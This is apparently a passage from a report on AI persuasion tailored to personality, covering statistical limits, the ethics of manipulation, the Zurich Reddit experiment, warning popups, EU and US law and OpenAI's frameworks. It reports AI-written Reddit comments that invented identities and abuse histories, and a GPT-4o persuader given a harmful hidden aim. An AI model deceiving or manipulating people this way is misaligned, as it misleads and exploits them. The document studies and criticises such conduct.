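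The choice of comparison can inflate a result even when the outcome stays the same. Simchon and colleagues estimated that a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000 than a typical match, and 11,405 more than the worst possible match. Both estimates come from the same ratings, and neither compares matched ads with the best single ad.

Small experiments add a lot of noise to the measured gains. Suppose the true gain is 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the PUPPET conversations. With 150 people in each group, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so an estimate has to be at least about 5 points from zero to be significant. Any significant estimate would therefore be more than 11 times the true gain, and nearly a third of the significant estimates would have the wrong sign.

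If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these exaggerated estimates. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck illustrate this with their own data. The effects of the ads they studied varied no more than we would expect by chance. But if they had published only their significant results for opinions of candidates, readers would have seen one ad that worked very well and three that backfired, one of them badly. Theorists might then have tried to explain what was special about those ads or their audiences.

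*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by analysing a complete archive of 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on one testing platform. The archive covers 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The personality studies described here have no comparable archive, so it's hard to say how much selective publication has inflated their results. Early estimates can shrink, as those for the iPhone ads did when Matz and colleagues repeated their first study with more people.

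### When the generic message is already strong

A strong generic message also leaves less for tailoring to add. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues during a Polish presidential election, in which a language model was just as persuasive when the researchers removed the personalisation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, suggest where this strength comes from. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, they told language models to persuade people by giving them information, and compared the models with human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. The models still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The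 researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. After the coaching, the models led these debaters by 4.1 points.

The lead disappeared when the researchers held the models to human speed and length. Without limits, the models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, and the difference between them and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models' factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the models' advantage evidently depended on how much they could write.

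Supplying more information may also explain some of the advantage that GPT-4 with personal data had over humans in the debates by Salvi and colleagues.

A long generic reply might also achieve some of what tailoring does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that making more claims may increase the chance that a person meets the argument that suits them best, although many claims may also just make a case look strong. In the invented example, a reply that combined the arguments of A and B might move high scorers by 6 points and low scorers by 5, so using a profile would add nothing. A one-line phone ad has room for only one appeal, so choosing the right one for the reader could matter more. This may partly explain why tailoring has looked more promising in advertising than in political conversations, though the two kinds of study also tend to use different outcomes and comparisons.

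The same experiments offer some evidence on how much people differ in what persuades them. The researchers divided participants into 49 groups using 14 demographic, political and psychological variables. The models were significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of these groups. There was little sign that humans were more persuasive in any group, so a campaign would have gained little or nothing by assigning humans to some groups and machines to others. Different groups might still favour different messages if the messages were equally informative and differed only in tone.

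### Do small gains matter across millions of people?

In the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation. If a campaign could hold such conversations with 10 million people whose opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, moving everyone another 0.43 points would carry 0.43% of them, or 43,000 people, past the midpoint. That could decide a close election. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck make a similar argument for ordinary ads, whose small effects may be worth paying for when the margin is narrow. But by the same calculation, the 2.29-point gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence would carry 229,000 people past the midpoint.

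The hard part is getting 10 million people to have these conversations. In the experiments on political opinions by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid. If only 1% of the 10 million finished a conversation, using the profile would move 430 people past the midpoint instead of 43,000. Most of the change in opinion might also fade before an election. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the gain from personal information faded at the same rate, the number of people moved past the midpoint would fall from 430 to about 63.

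Opponents can also send messages, and if two campaigns use the same data and similar models on the same voters, much of what each gains from tailoring will cancel out. In real elections, persuasion has often been hard to detect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a very small effect on the Democratic vote share. They also cite a review by Kalla and Broockman, who concluded that in general elections the effects of early persuasion fade by election day and attempts close to the day reliably fail.

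These limits apply less to a company whose chatbot people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the company wouldn't have to pay them to start a conversation. No opposing campaign takes part in these conversations, and the company could return to the same subject many times. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

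## When is it wrong to tailor persuasion to someone's psychology?

Philosophers mostly approach the question of whether a company may tailor persuasion to its users' personalities by asking what manipulation is, and they disagree. In the main accounts, the wrong lies either in hiding the influence or in distorting how the reader thinks, and a persuader can do one without the other. None of these accounts implies that adapting a message to its reader is wrong in itself.

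### An advertisement for an anxious reader

Suppose an investment firm sells a fund that might double a customer's money but is more likely to lose half of it. A language model infers from a woman's posts that she is high in neuroticism, and the firm shows her an ad written for anxious people: "Prices go up every month. Will your savings be enough when you need them? Applications close on Friday." Every claim in the ad is true, and the small print states the risk.

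*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Victims of manipulation don't fully understand why they acted as they did, unlike someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint. Manipulators usually also exploit a weakness in how people make decisions, and target a particular person's weakness if they can. On this account, only the hiddenness is essential, but targeting makes manipulation more worrying because targeted manipulation is likely to work better.

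The investment ad is hidden influence in this sense. The reader knows it is an ad, but she doesn't know that the firm has classed her as anxious and chosen its words accordingly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it's hard to say how much a persuader would have to reveal. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, for example, doesn't explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that people already understand roughly why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if people were wrong about the reason, for instance if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to drive people from smoking to drinking.

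This answer makes manipulation depend on what people expect. If everyone came to expect ads written for their personality, the investment ad might no longer count as hidden influence, although it would frighten the reader just as much.

Robert Noggle surveys the alternatives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis but not the investment ad, because the reader thinks about her savings before she decides. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which condemns too much, including dressing up for a job interview.

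Another account treats manipulation as trickery that gives people faulty mental states. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on less important things. The investment ad may leave all the reader's beliefs true but make her too afraid of inflation, and more aware of Friday's deadline than of the likely loss. Some philosophers think the persuader must consider the fear excessive, so a copywriter who sincerely expected inflation to ruin the reader wouldn't be manipulating her. Others think it is enough that the fear actually is excessive.

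A requirement about the persuader's state of mind is hard to apply to machines. A firm could have a program test hundreds of ads and keep whichever sells best to each kind of reader. The program might frighten anxious people even though nobody at the firm had planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses, including dropping the requirement of intent. A less drastic one is to call the result manipulative if the designers took too little care to prevent it. That seems fair to a firm that gives its program neuroticism scores, because the firm could easily foresee that the program might select frightening ads.

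El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops language models. In their terms, rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Manipulation is a process harm even if the person ends up richer. Outcome harms, such as losing money, can also follow from rational persuasion. For example, good arguments for a healthier diet could lead someone to develop an eating disorder.

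El-Sayed and colleagues see "little inherent process harm in personalisation". If someone has a history of burnout, giving them reasons to take a break from work is part of rational persuasion. But personalisation can also make manipulation more effective. One of their examples is frightening highly neurotic people into an anxious decision, which closely resembles the investment ad.

Two variations show where the accounts differ. In the first, the firm adds a line to the frightening ad: "We wrote this for you because your posts suggest that you worry about money." In the second, it secretly picks out anxious readers but shows them a plain warning that the fund will probably lose money and that they shouldn't buy it if a loss would keep them awake. The table shows how each account would probably classify the ads.

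| Ad | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Process harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening, tailoring secret | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Frightening, tailoring declared | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Plain warning, tailoring secret | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

Susser and colleagues accept verdicts like those in the first column. In one of their examples, friends parade martinis in front of someone who loves them but shouldn't drink. They argue that this isn't manipulation because the person can see what the friends are doing. Other friends quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight. This is manipulation, even though the person agrees that drinking would be a mistake. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though their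 targets almost certainly notice them.

The argument for the hidden-influence account is that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. But disclosing the tailoring made no significant difference in Matz and colleagues' iPhone study, which suggests that knowing about an influence may not give people much control over it.

A declaration is still useful, because the reader can then correct a wrong profile or avoid the firm. But it removes the secrecy but not the fear, so it makes sense to judge the two separately instead of arguing over which counts as manipulation. The philosopher Sophie Gibert takes a similar approach, arguing that manipulation is wrong only if it infringes some independent right. Her critics reply that she then has to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation.

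### Don't teachers and doctors do the same?

Teachers, doctors and friends adapt to their listeners all the time. A good teacher wouldn't give a nervous pupil and an overconfident one the same talk before an exam. El-Sayed and colleagues treat some adaptation as a duty, because an argument isn't rational persuasion if the listener doesn't understand its language or technical vocabulary. A health service could reasonably explain an operation differently to an anxious patient, and correcting a false belief may require addressing the person's own reasons for holding it. People also seek out persuasion when they share its aim. El-Sayed and colleagues mention widespread demand for it in educational coaching and weight management.

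Defenders of tailoring can add that there is often no neutral way to present a choice. A surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear about survival. Defenders can argue that since the firm has to choose some wording, it may as well choose wording that suits the reader.

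The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with an example. A man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump someone off the train just before the doors close because they are competing for the same job. Similarly, although the firm inevitably influences its readers, it can avoid choosing words because they exploit a reader's anxiety.

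The comparison with doctors also leaves out the relationship between doctor and patient. Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher, suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. A patient has come for advice, expects the doctor to notice that she is nervous and to act in her interest, and can ask why the doctor is putting things a certain way. The reader of the investment ad has no such arrangement with the firm. But a chatbot could have one with a patient who had asked it to take her anxiety into account, so this argument makes some uses of tailoring easier to justify than others but doesn't rule out tailoring by machines.

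### What might make a machine different?

People form opinions about each other's personalities without asking permission, but usually from what they have seen for themselves. A company can use information that people gave for another purpose, or that someone else gave about them. Susser and colleagues describe how Cambridge Analytica got much of its data. A few hundred thousand people took a personality quiz on Facebook and gave the quiz app access to their accounts. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, who had not agreed to this. In total, up to 87 million people may have been affected.

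Even people who knowingly share data may not expect what is inferred from it. Someone who likes Hello Kitty on Facebook probably doesn't mean to disclose anything about their conscientiousness. Asking for consent to the inference itself would address this objection and give people a chance to correct the many profiles that are wrong.

The company's knowledge is also one-sided. A salesperson in a shop sizes up customers, but the customers can see this and size up the salesperson too. A platform compares each user with millions of others and may find weaknesses that the user has never noticed, while the user learns nothing comparable about the platform.

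Scale alone is a weaker objection. A program can hold far more conversations than any salesperson, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that humans can't review them all. Scale multiplies the damage from a bad message, but it doesn't make a helpful message wrong. Long conversations may be a more specific danger, because a chatbot can adjust to each reply and persuade someone in steps too small to notice.

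Political tailoring raises a further objection because voters make decisions for each other as well as for themselves. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence on votes threatens both collective self-government and the individual voter's autonomy. Suppose a candidate sends anxious voters messages about crime and voters high in openness messages about new ideas for the schools. Opponents can't answer messages they never see, and voters can't check whether the promises are compatible.

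Canvassers have long said different things to different voters, and a message about an issue that matters to a voter may inform them better than a general one. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a democracy shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A candidate worried about both crime and schools could meet these conditions while choosing which to mention to each voter, but one who raised whatever fear a voter's profile suggested would not, even if all the messages were public.

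Finally, the persuader may gain from the other person's loss. The legal scholar Ryan Calo considers online influence most worrying when the two sides' interests diverge, as they did when GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim in the PUPPET study. But a good aim doesn't automatically justify manipulation. Suppose a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Many people would think he did the right thing overall, but that an honest way of doing it would have been better. Philosophers call such a wrong "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it.

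### Is it wrong even if it barely works?

Personal information made the conversations in the *Levers* experiments only slightly more persuasive. If tailoring to personality has a similarly small effect, it may not seem very worrying.

That would follow if harm were all that mattered. Suppose a million anxious people see the investment ad and 1,050 of them buy, compared with 1,000 who would have bought after a generic ad. If each buyer loses £2,000 on average, the tailoring has cost 50 people a total of £100,000, but the firm tried to exploit the anxiety of all one million.

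Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation has to succeed to count as manipulation, but that a "manipulative practice" can be objectionable even when it fails. They compare this with lying, where someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has still lied, although they have deceived no one. They also think the firm can manipulate a reader who would have bought the fund anyway. People want to make up their own minds, just as someone may want to choose their own furniture even if a decorator would choose better.

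Effectiveness still matters to these definitions. Susser and colleagues call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers only outputs that are likely both to convince people and to damage their decision-making. If tailoring to neuroticism almost never affected anyone, a well-informed company would have no reason to expect it to work, and the ad might not meet either definition. An objection based on what the company set out to do and how it got its data is safer, because neither depends on the size of the effect.

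Small effects also weaken the case for tailoring. If a firm gains little from using personality data, even a modest objection may outweigh the benefit. Even for a good cause such as vaccination, campaign organizers would have to explain why they needed people's trait profiles when a better generic message might achieve more.

### Are some people easier targets?

If some personalities are easier to persuade, harmful persuasion will mostly harm the people who have them. A firm could take advantage of this without tailoring its words. It could identify the people who respond to ads in general and send them the same ad as everyone else, but more often.

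Researchers don't yet know which personalities would need protection, and the findings on agreeable people conflict. A person's circumstances may be a better guide than their traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who are financially or emotionally desperate are especially vulnerable to pressure, and El-Sayed and colleagues list mental health and the timing of a message among the things that affect how susceptible someone is.

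In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers as young as 14 felt stressed, anxious or useless. The newspaper said advertisers could use this information to target them. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools to target ads in this way. Susser and colleagues consider the practice clearly manipulative if it took place. They also note that US authorities watch many communities of colour more closely than white communities, which leaves more data about them for a manipulator to use.

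Protecting vulnerable people has its own problems. If health campaigns avoided people who are easy to persuade, those people would miss useful advice. Calling people easily manipulated can also become a way of dismissing their choices, particularly if they have little money or education. And a company would have to profile its users to find out which ones to protect. Banning a tactic for everyone, such as frightening people into buying investments, would avoid the need for this profiling.

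### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers face some of the same ethical questions when they study persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The team used r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose records Chen and colleagues, among others, had studied. The forum had about 3.8 million members, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

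According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they randomly assigned each post they answered to one of three kinds of reply:

- For generic replies, the language models saw only the post.
- For personalised replies, they also saw the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments.
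- For "community aligned" replies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on comments that had changed people's minds.

The models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply before one of the team's accounts posted it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the model that inferred personal details. The instructions included the false claim that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

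The table shows how often each kind of comment earned a "delta", the forum's award for changing an author's view.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The results for personalised and generic replies differed by only 1.2 percentage points. If the three AI groups were about the same size, the confidence interval for this difference runs from about −7 to 9.5 points, so the experiment can't show whether personalisation helped or hurt. To detect a true difference of 1.2 points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 15,000 posts in each group, but they had 478 in total. The generic replies were also quite specific to each poster, because the models had read the poster's reasons in the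 post. The personal details used for tailoring were demographic and political, so the experiment didn't test tailoring to personality.

The advantage over humans is much larger, but the comparison favours the AI. Each AI reply was the best of 16 attempts, while the human figure includes every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones. A fairer comparison is with individual users who comment often. The generic replies earned deltas at a higher rate than about 98% of these users and about 96% of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts had since disappeared. If authors who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high.

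Some of the AI's success may have come from lies. The forum's moderators found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces their announcement, including part of a comment in which the AI claimed to have been abused at 15. The abstract gives no separate results for comments with invented experiences, so we can't tell from it how much they contributed.

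These comments were manipulative on any of the three accounts. They hid who was writing and why, and they gave readers false beliefs about the writer's experience. Most of this also applies to the generic comments if they included invented experiences. Using personal profiles also invaded privacy, but a false story about abuse would have been wrong without them.

### The complaint and the researchers' defence

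The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as they had planned. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise, review how it had approved the study and advise against publication. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments they originally planned to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

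The commission replied that it had investigated the complaint and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it had no legal power to stop publication, and the university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators made all this public on 26 April.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports other researchers' reactions. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. Trust was also a theme in the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement. These comments show that many members were angry, but they aren't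 a survey of the public, and people who didn't mind the experiment had less reason to comment. They also can't show how people would feel about personalised arguments if they were told that an AI wrote them.

Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers defended their experiment by arguing that earlier ones had taken place in artificial settings, often with paid participants, and couldn't show how people behave when they don't suspect anyone is trying to persuade them. They said malicious users of AI wouldn't ask for consent, so a realistic test had to do without it. They also pointed out that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their views, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that their 13 active accounts posted very little compared with the forum's 7,000 posts a day. They had started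 with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks.

The argument about realism has some merit. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. But such a copy can't show whether a poster would have changed their mind after reading a new comment, and Chen and colleagues found that language models are poor at predicting this.

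But the need for realism doesn't justify everything the researchers did. They could have asked the moderators and Reddit for permission, or recruited members who agreed to receive some AI comments over several months without knowing which ones. They didn't need to invent a history of abuse to find out whether AI arguments persuade people. Their checks for harm didn't prevent this invention, which suggests that they were looking for offensive content and didn't count the deception itself as a harm. People who ask for counterarguments on a forum that bans undisclosed AI have not agreed to receive them from a machine with a false identity.

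The researchers said that the ethics committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. But a university spokesperson said that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research with high social value, but that researchers should engage with the communities they study when planning the research.

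Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing formal legal demands. By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. The university promised an investigation and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers have since apologised, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

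The moderators had argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on communities without permission. But the forum's members have already been harmed, and withholding the results keeps other researchers from properly examining what the experiment produced. The main figures were already public, and when the researchers closed access to their draft, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded.

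## What protects people, and does it work?

Researchers have tested very few defences against tailoring to personality. The one they have tested most directly, a warning that an ad matches the reader's personality, barely changed how persuasive people found the ad. European law forbids much of this tailoring in political advertising but restricts it less in commercial advertising. AI companies' own rules deal mainly with election campaigns and ads that appear beside a conversation. Tailoring inside a private conversation is harder to control because hardly anyone outside the company could detect it.

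### Warning people about a matched ad

*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) proposed a browser extension that would gradually learn its user's personality and warn them when a political ad seemed to match it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested this kind of warning in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025). They recruited people whose openness scores were in the top or bottom 30% and showed each person 15 political ads, 10 of which matched their openness. A popup covered five of the matching ads until the participant closed it. In the second and third studies, the popup began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

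Participants rated how persuasive each ad was on a five-point scale. The table shows how ratings differed from those of matching ads without a popup, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Study | Participants | Untargeted ad | Matching ad with popup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | −0.215 (−0.369 to −0.061) | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) |
| 2a | 432 | −0.149 (−0.287 to −0.011) | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) |
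| 2b | 669 | −0.171 (−0.328 to −0.014) | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) |

The popup had a statistically significant effect only in Study 2b. To find out whether the effects were negligible, Carrella and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within a range around zero that researchers consider too small to matter. They used their software's default range, a tenth of a standard deviation on each side of zero, or −0.126 to 0.126 points. All three intervals were inside this range (the farthest any extended from zero was −0.115, in Study 2b), so they concluded that the popup had no practically relevant effect. They hadn't preregistered this test.

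That range is too wide for this question, because the advantage of matching ads was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. An effect of 0.12 would remove more than half of that advantage and still fall inside the range. In Study 2b, the popup removed 0.063 of 0.171 points, or 37%. If the three samples are treated as independent and weighted by precision, the average reduction is about 0.04 points (0.003 to 0.08), roughly a quarter of the average advantage. The popup probably helped a little, but most of the advantage remained.

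The design may have hidden some of the popup's effect. Carrella and colleagues told participants that the popup would appear before some but not all of the targeted ads, which could have made them suspicious of the other ads too. A pilot study with 565 people avoided this by showing popups to only one of two groups. It also found no significant effect, but it had only a 25% chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about.

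Participants also knew that the researchers had learned their personality from a questionnaire they had agreed to fill in. A warning about secret profiling might provoke a stronger reaction, since earlier research suggests that ads work less well when people find out the advertiser inferred things about them. But some participants may have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them.

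These results concern ratings of ads that differed in openness, among people with fairly extreme scores. They don't show whether a warning changes what people believe, or whether it would help with other traits. The untargeted ads were also mismatched, not generic.

A working browser extension would also give false warnings, because ads often suit people by coincidence. Suppose that out of 1,000 political ads a person sees, campaigns aimed 100 at people with that person's level of openness. If the extension flags 90 of these and 270 of the other 900, three-quarters of its warnings will be false. The extension would also have to build a personality profile of its user, who may want to keep that kind of data from advertisers.

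### Teaching people to recognise a match

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested whether teaching people about their own personality helps them spot ads targeted at them. They showed young British women ten beauty ads from Matz and colleagues' Facebook research, half written for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked whether each ad was targeted at them. The women were right 90% of the time if they had just filled in an extraversion questionnaire and seen how they compared with other people, and 64% of the time if they had instead received feedback on an unrelated characteristic, how readily they interact with technology.

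In a second experiment, people improved even without the feedback. Those who only filled in the extraversion questionnaire were right 83% of the time, compared with 67% for those who filled in the technology questionnaire. Reading a description of extraversion made almost no difference (72%, compared with 70% for a description of the technology measure).

The researchers used the questionnaire to decide which answers were correct, so a woman who had just read "You are extraverted" knew which ads to identify as aimed at her. In ordinary life nobody tells people which trait an advertiser has chosen, and many ads aren't aimed at a personality. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also didn't measure whether recognising a match made the ads less persuasive. The popup studies suggest that it might not, since telling people that an ad matched them had so little effect. Recognising a match could still be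 useful if it leads people to change their privacy settings or complain.

### What European law forbids

The investment firm from the previous section used inferred neuroticism scores to frighten anxious people into buying a risky fund. Four sets of EU rules could apply to a firm like this or to a political campaign that used the same methods.

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two relevant bans. One covers AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, as EPR, a European network of disability services, explains. Both took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of a company's global annual turnover, according to the lawyers Evans and Nance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's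 rules for high-risk systems, but not these bans.

Personality isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. The firm could therefore pick out anxious readers without breaking the second ban, unless their anxiety amounted to a disability or the firm was really looking for people in financial trouble. The first ban can apply whatever the trait, but the law firm Arthur Cox notes that all its conditions must be met. The technique must be manipulative, impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them, or be meant to lead them, to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Significant harm must also be at least reasonably likely. The distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to the law blog Inside Privacy's account of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

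The frightening ad might meet these conditions, but that would be hard to prove. In the invented example, nobody could say which 50 of the 1,050 buyers bought the fund because of the wording. A regulator would probably need the firm's own test results or internal messages. If the tailoring only led people to buy a slightly more expensive phone, the harm would be too small for the ban to apply.

Data protection law covers trait scores more directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an inferred score about an identifiable person is personal data, and the company needs a legal basis for producing it, such as consent. People who know they are being profiled for direct marketing can object, and the company must then stop. The GDPR gives the strictest protection to "special categories" of data, such as health, religion and political opinions. Personality is not one of these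 categories, but a trait score could still reveal information that falls into one. For example, if the company treated very high neuroticism as a sign of an anxiety disorder, it would be handling health data.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a similar gap. It bans ads that use profiling based on special categories of personal data, and all ads that use profiling to target children. Article 25 bans platform designs that deceive or manipulate users, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this ban applies only where the GDPR does not. Ads matched to an adult's extraversion would usually break none of these rules.

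The rules for political advertising are much stricter. The European Union's regulation on the subject, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, lets campaigns and platforms use personal data to target online political ads only under three conditions:

- The organisation responsible for the data collected it from the person concerned.
- That person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
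- The targeting doesn't involve profiling with special categories of data.

These conditions would rule out Cambridge Analytica's use of data about quiz-takers' friends. They would probably also rule out scores that a platform infers from people's Likes, because the regulation's preamble describes inferred data as indirectly collected. A platform could argue that users supplied the Likes and that the score is only a calculation, but it would still need their explicit consent. A campaign that used openness scores to guess people's politics would break the third condition whether or not the guesses were right.

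The regulation doesn't ban personality tailoring altogether, since a voter can meet the first two conditions by filling in a Big Five questionnaire and agreeing to receive political ads based on it. Parties can send newsletters to their members without meeting the conditions, but only if they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message. A party that sent its extraverted members a different newsletter would lose this exemption.

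The regulation also relies on disclosure. With each ad, people must be able to find out which groups it was aimed at, which kinds of data were used to choose them and whether AI was used. The popup studies give little reason to expect this information to make readers resist the ad, although it does help researchers and journalists.

In practice, the law has done more than limit some kinds of targeting. Pulse-Z, a European journalism project, describes building a database of potential voters legally as nearly impossible. According to reports cited in the encyclopedia entry *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU. Their decision removes the main channel for paid personality targeting, but it also stops small parties from buying ordinary ads from them.

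### What applies in the United States

US law has no equivalent of these political advertising rules. Federal law bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, but the ban doesn't cover election campaigning. The Federal Trade Commission could use it against an investment ad that misled people, but would have a harder case against an ad that frightened people with true statements.

Some state privacy laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, as OpenAI tells its users. California's law is especially relevant to personality because its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends". Californians can ask a company what it has inferred about them and tell it not to sell or share that information. Another California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them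 something or influence their vote. A company can comply by disclosing that the bot is artificial, without disclosing that it has a profile of the person's traits.

### Is persuasion still a risk that AI companies track?

Companies that develop the most capable models publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". OpenAI's models had reached "medium" for persuasion when the company stopped evaluating persuasion under the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

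The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability, and persuasion isn't one of them. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that including persuasion had been one of the first version's strengths, and that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

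In May 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws in California and the EU. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability for testing models on cyberattacks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company prefers to monitor how people use its models after release.

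Developers can also measure persuasion before releasing a model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on tens of thousands of people, and a developer could run a smaller version of that experiment with and without a trait profile. OpenAI reasonably argues that monitoring is better at finding influence operations, which involve many accounts and messages.

The framework is also poorly suited to the harm that personality tailoring is likely to do. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In the invented example, the investment ad cost 50 people a total of £100,000. Thousands of firms doing the same could cause losses of hundreds of millions of pounds without any single incident coming close to the $1 billion threshold.

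OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, the company was still applying the framework in *Path to Astra* and linking to the April 2025 announcement.

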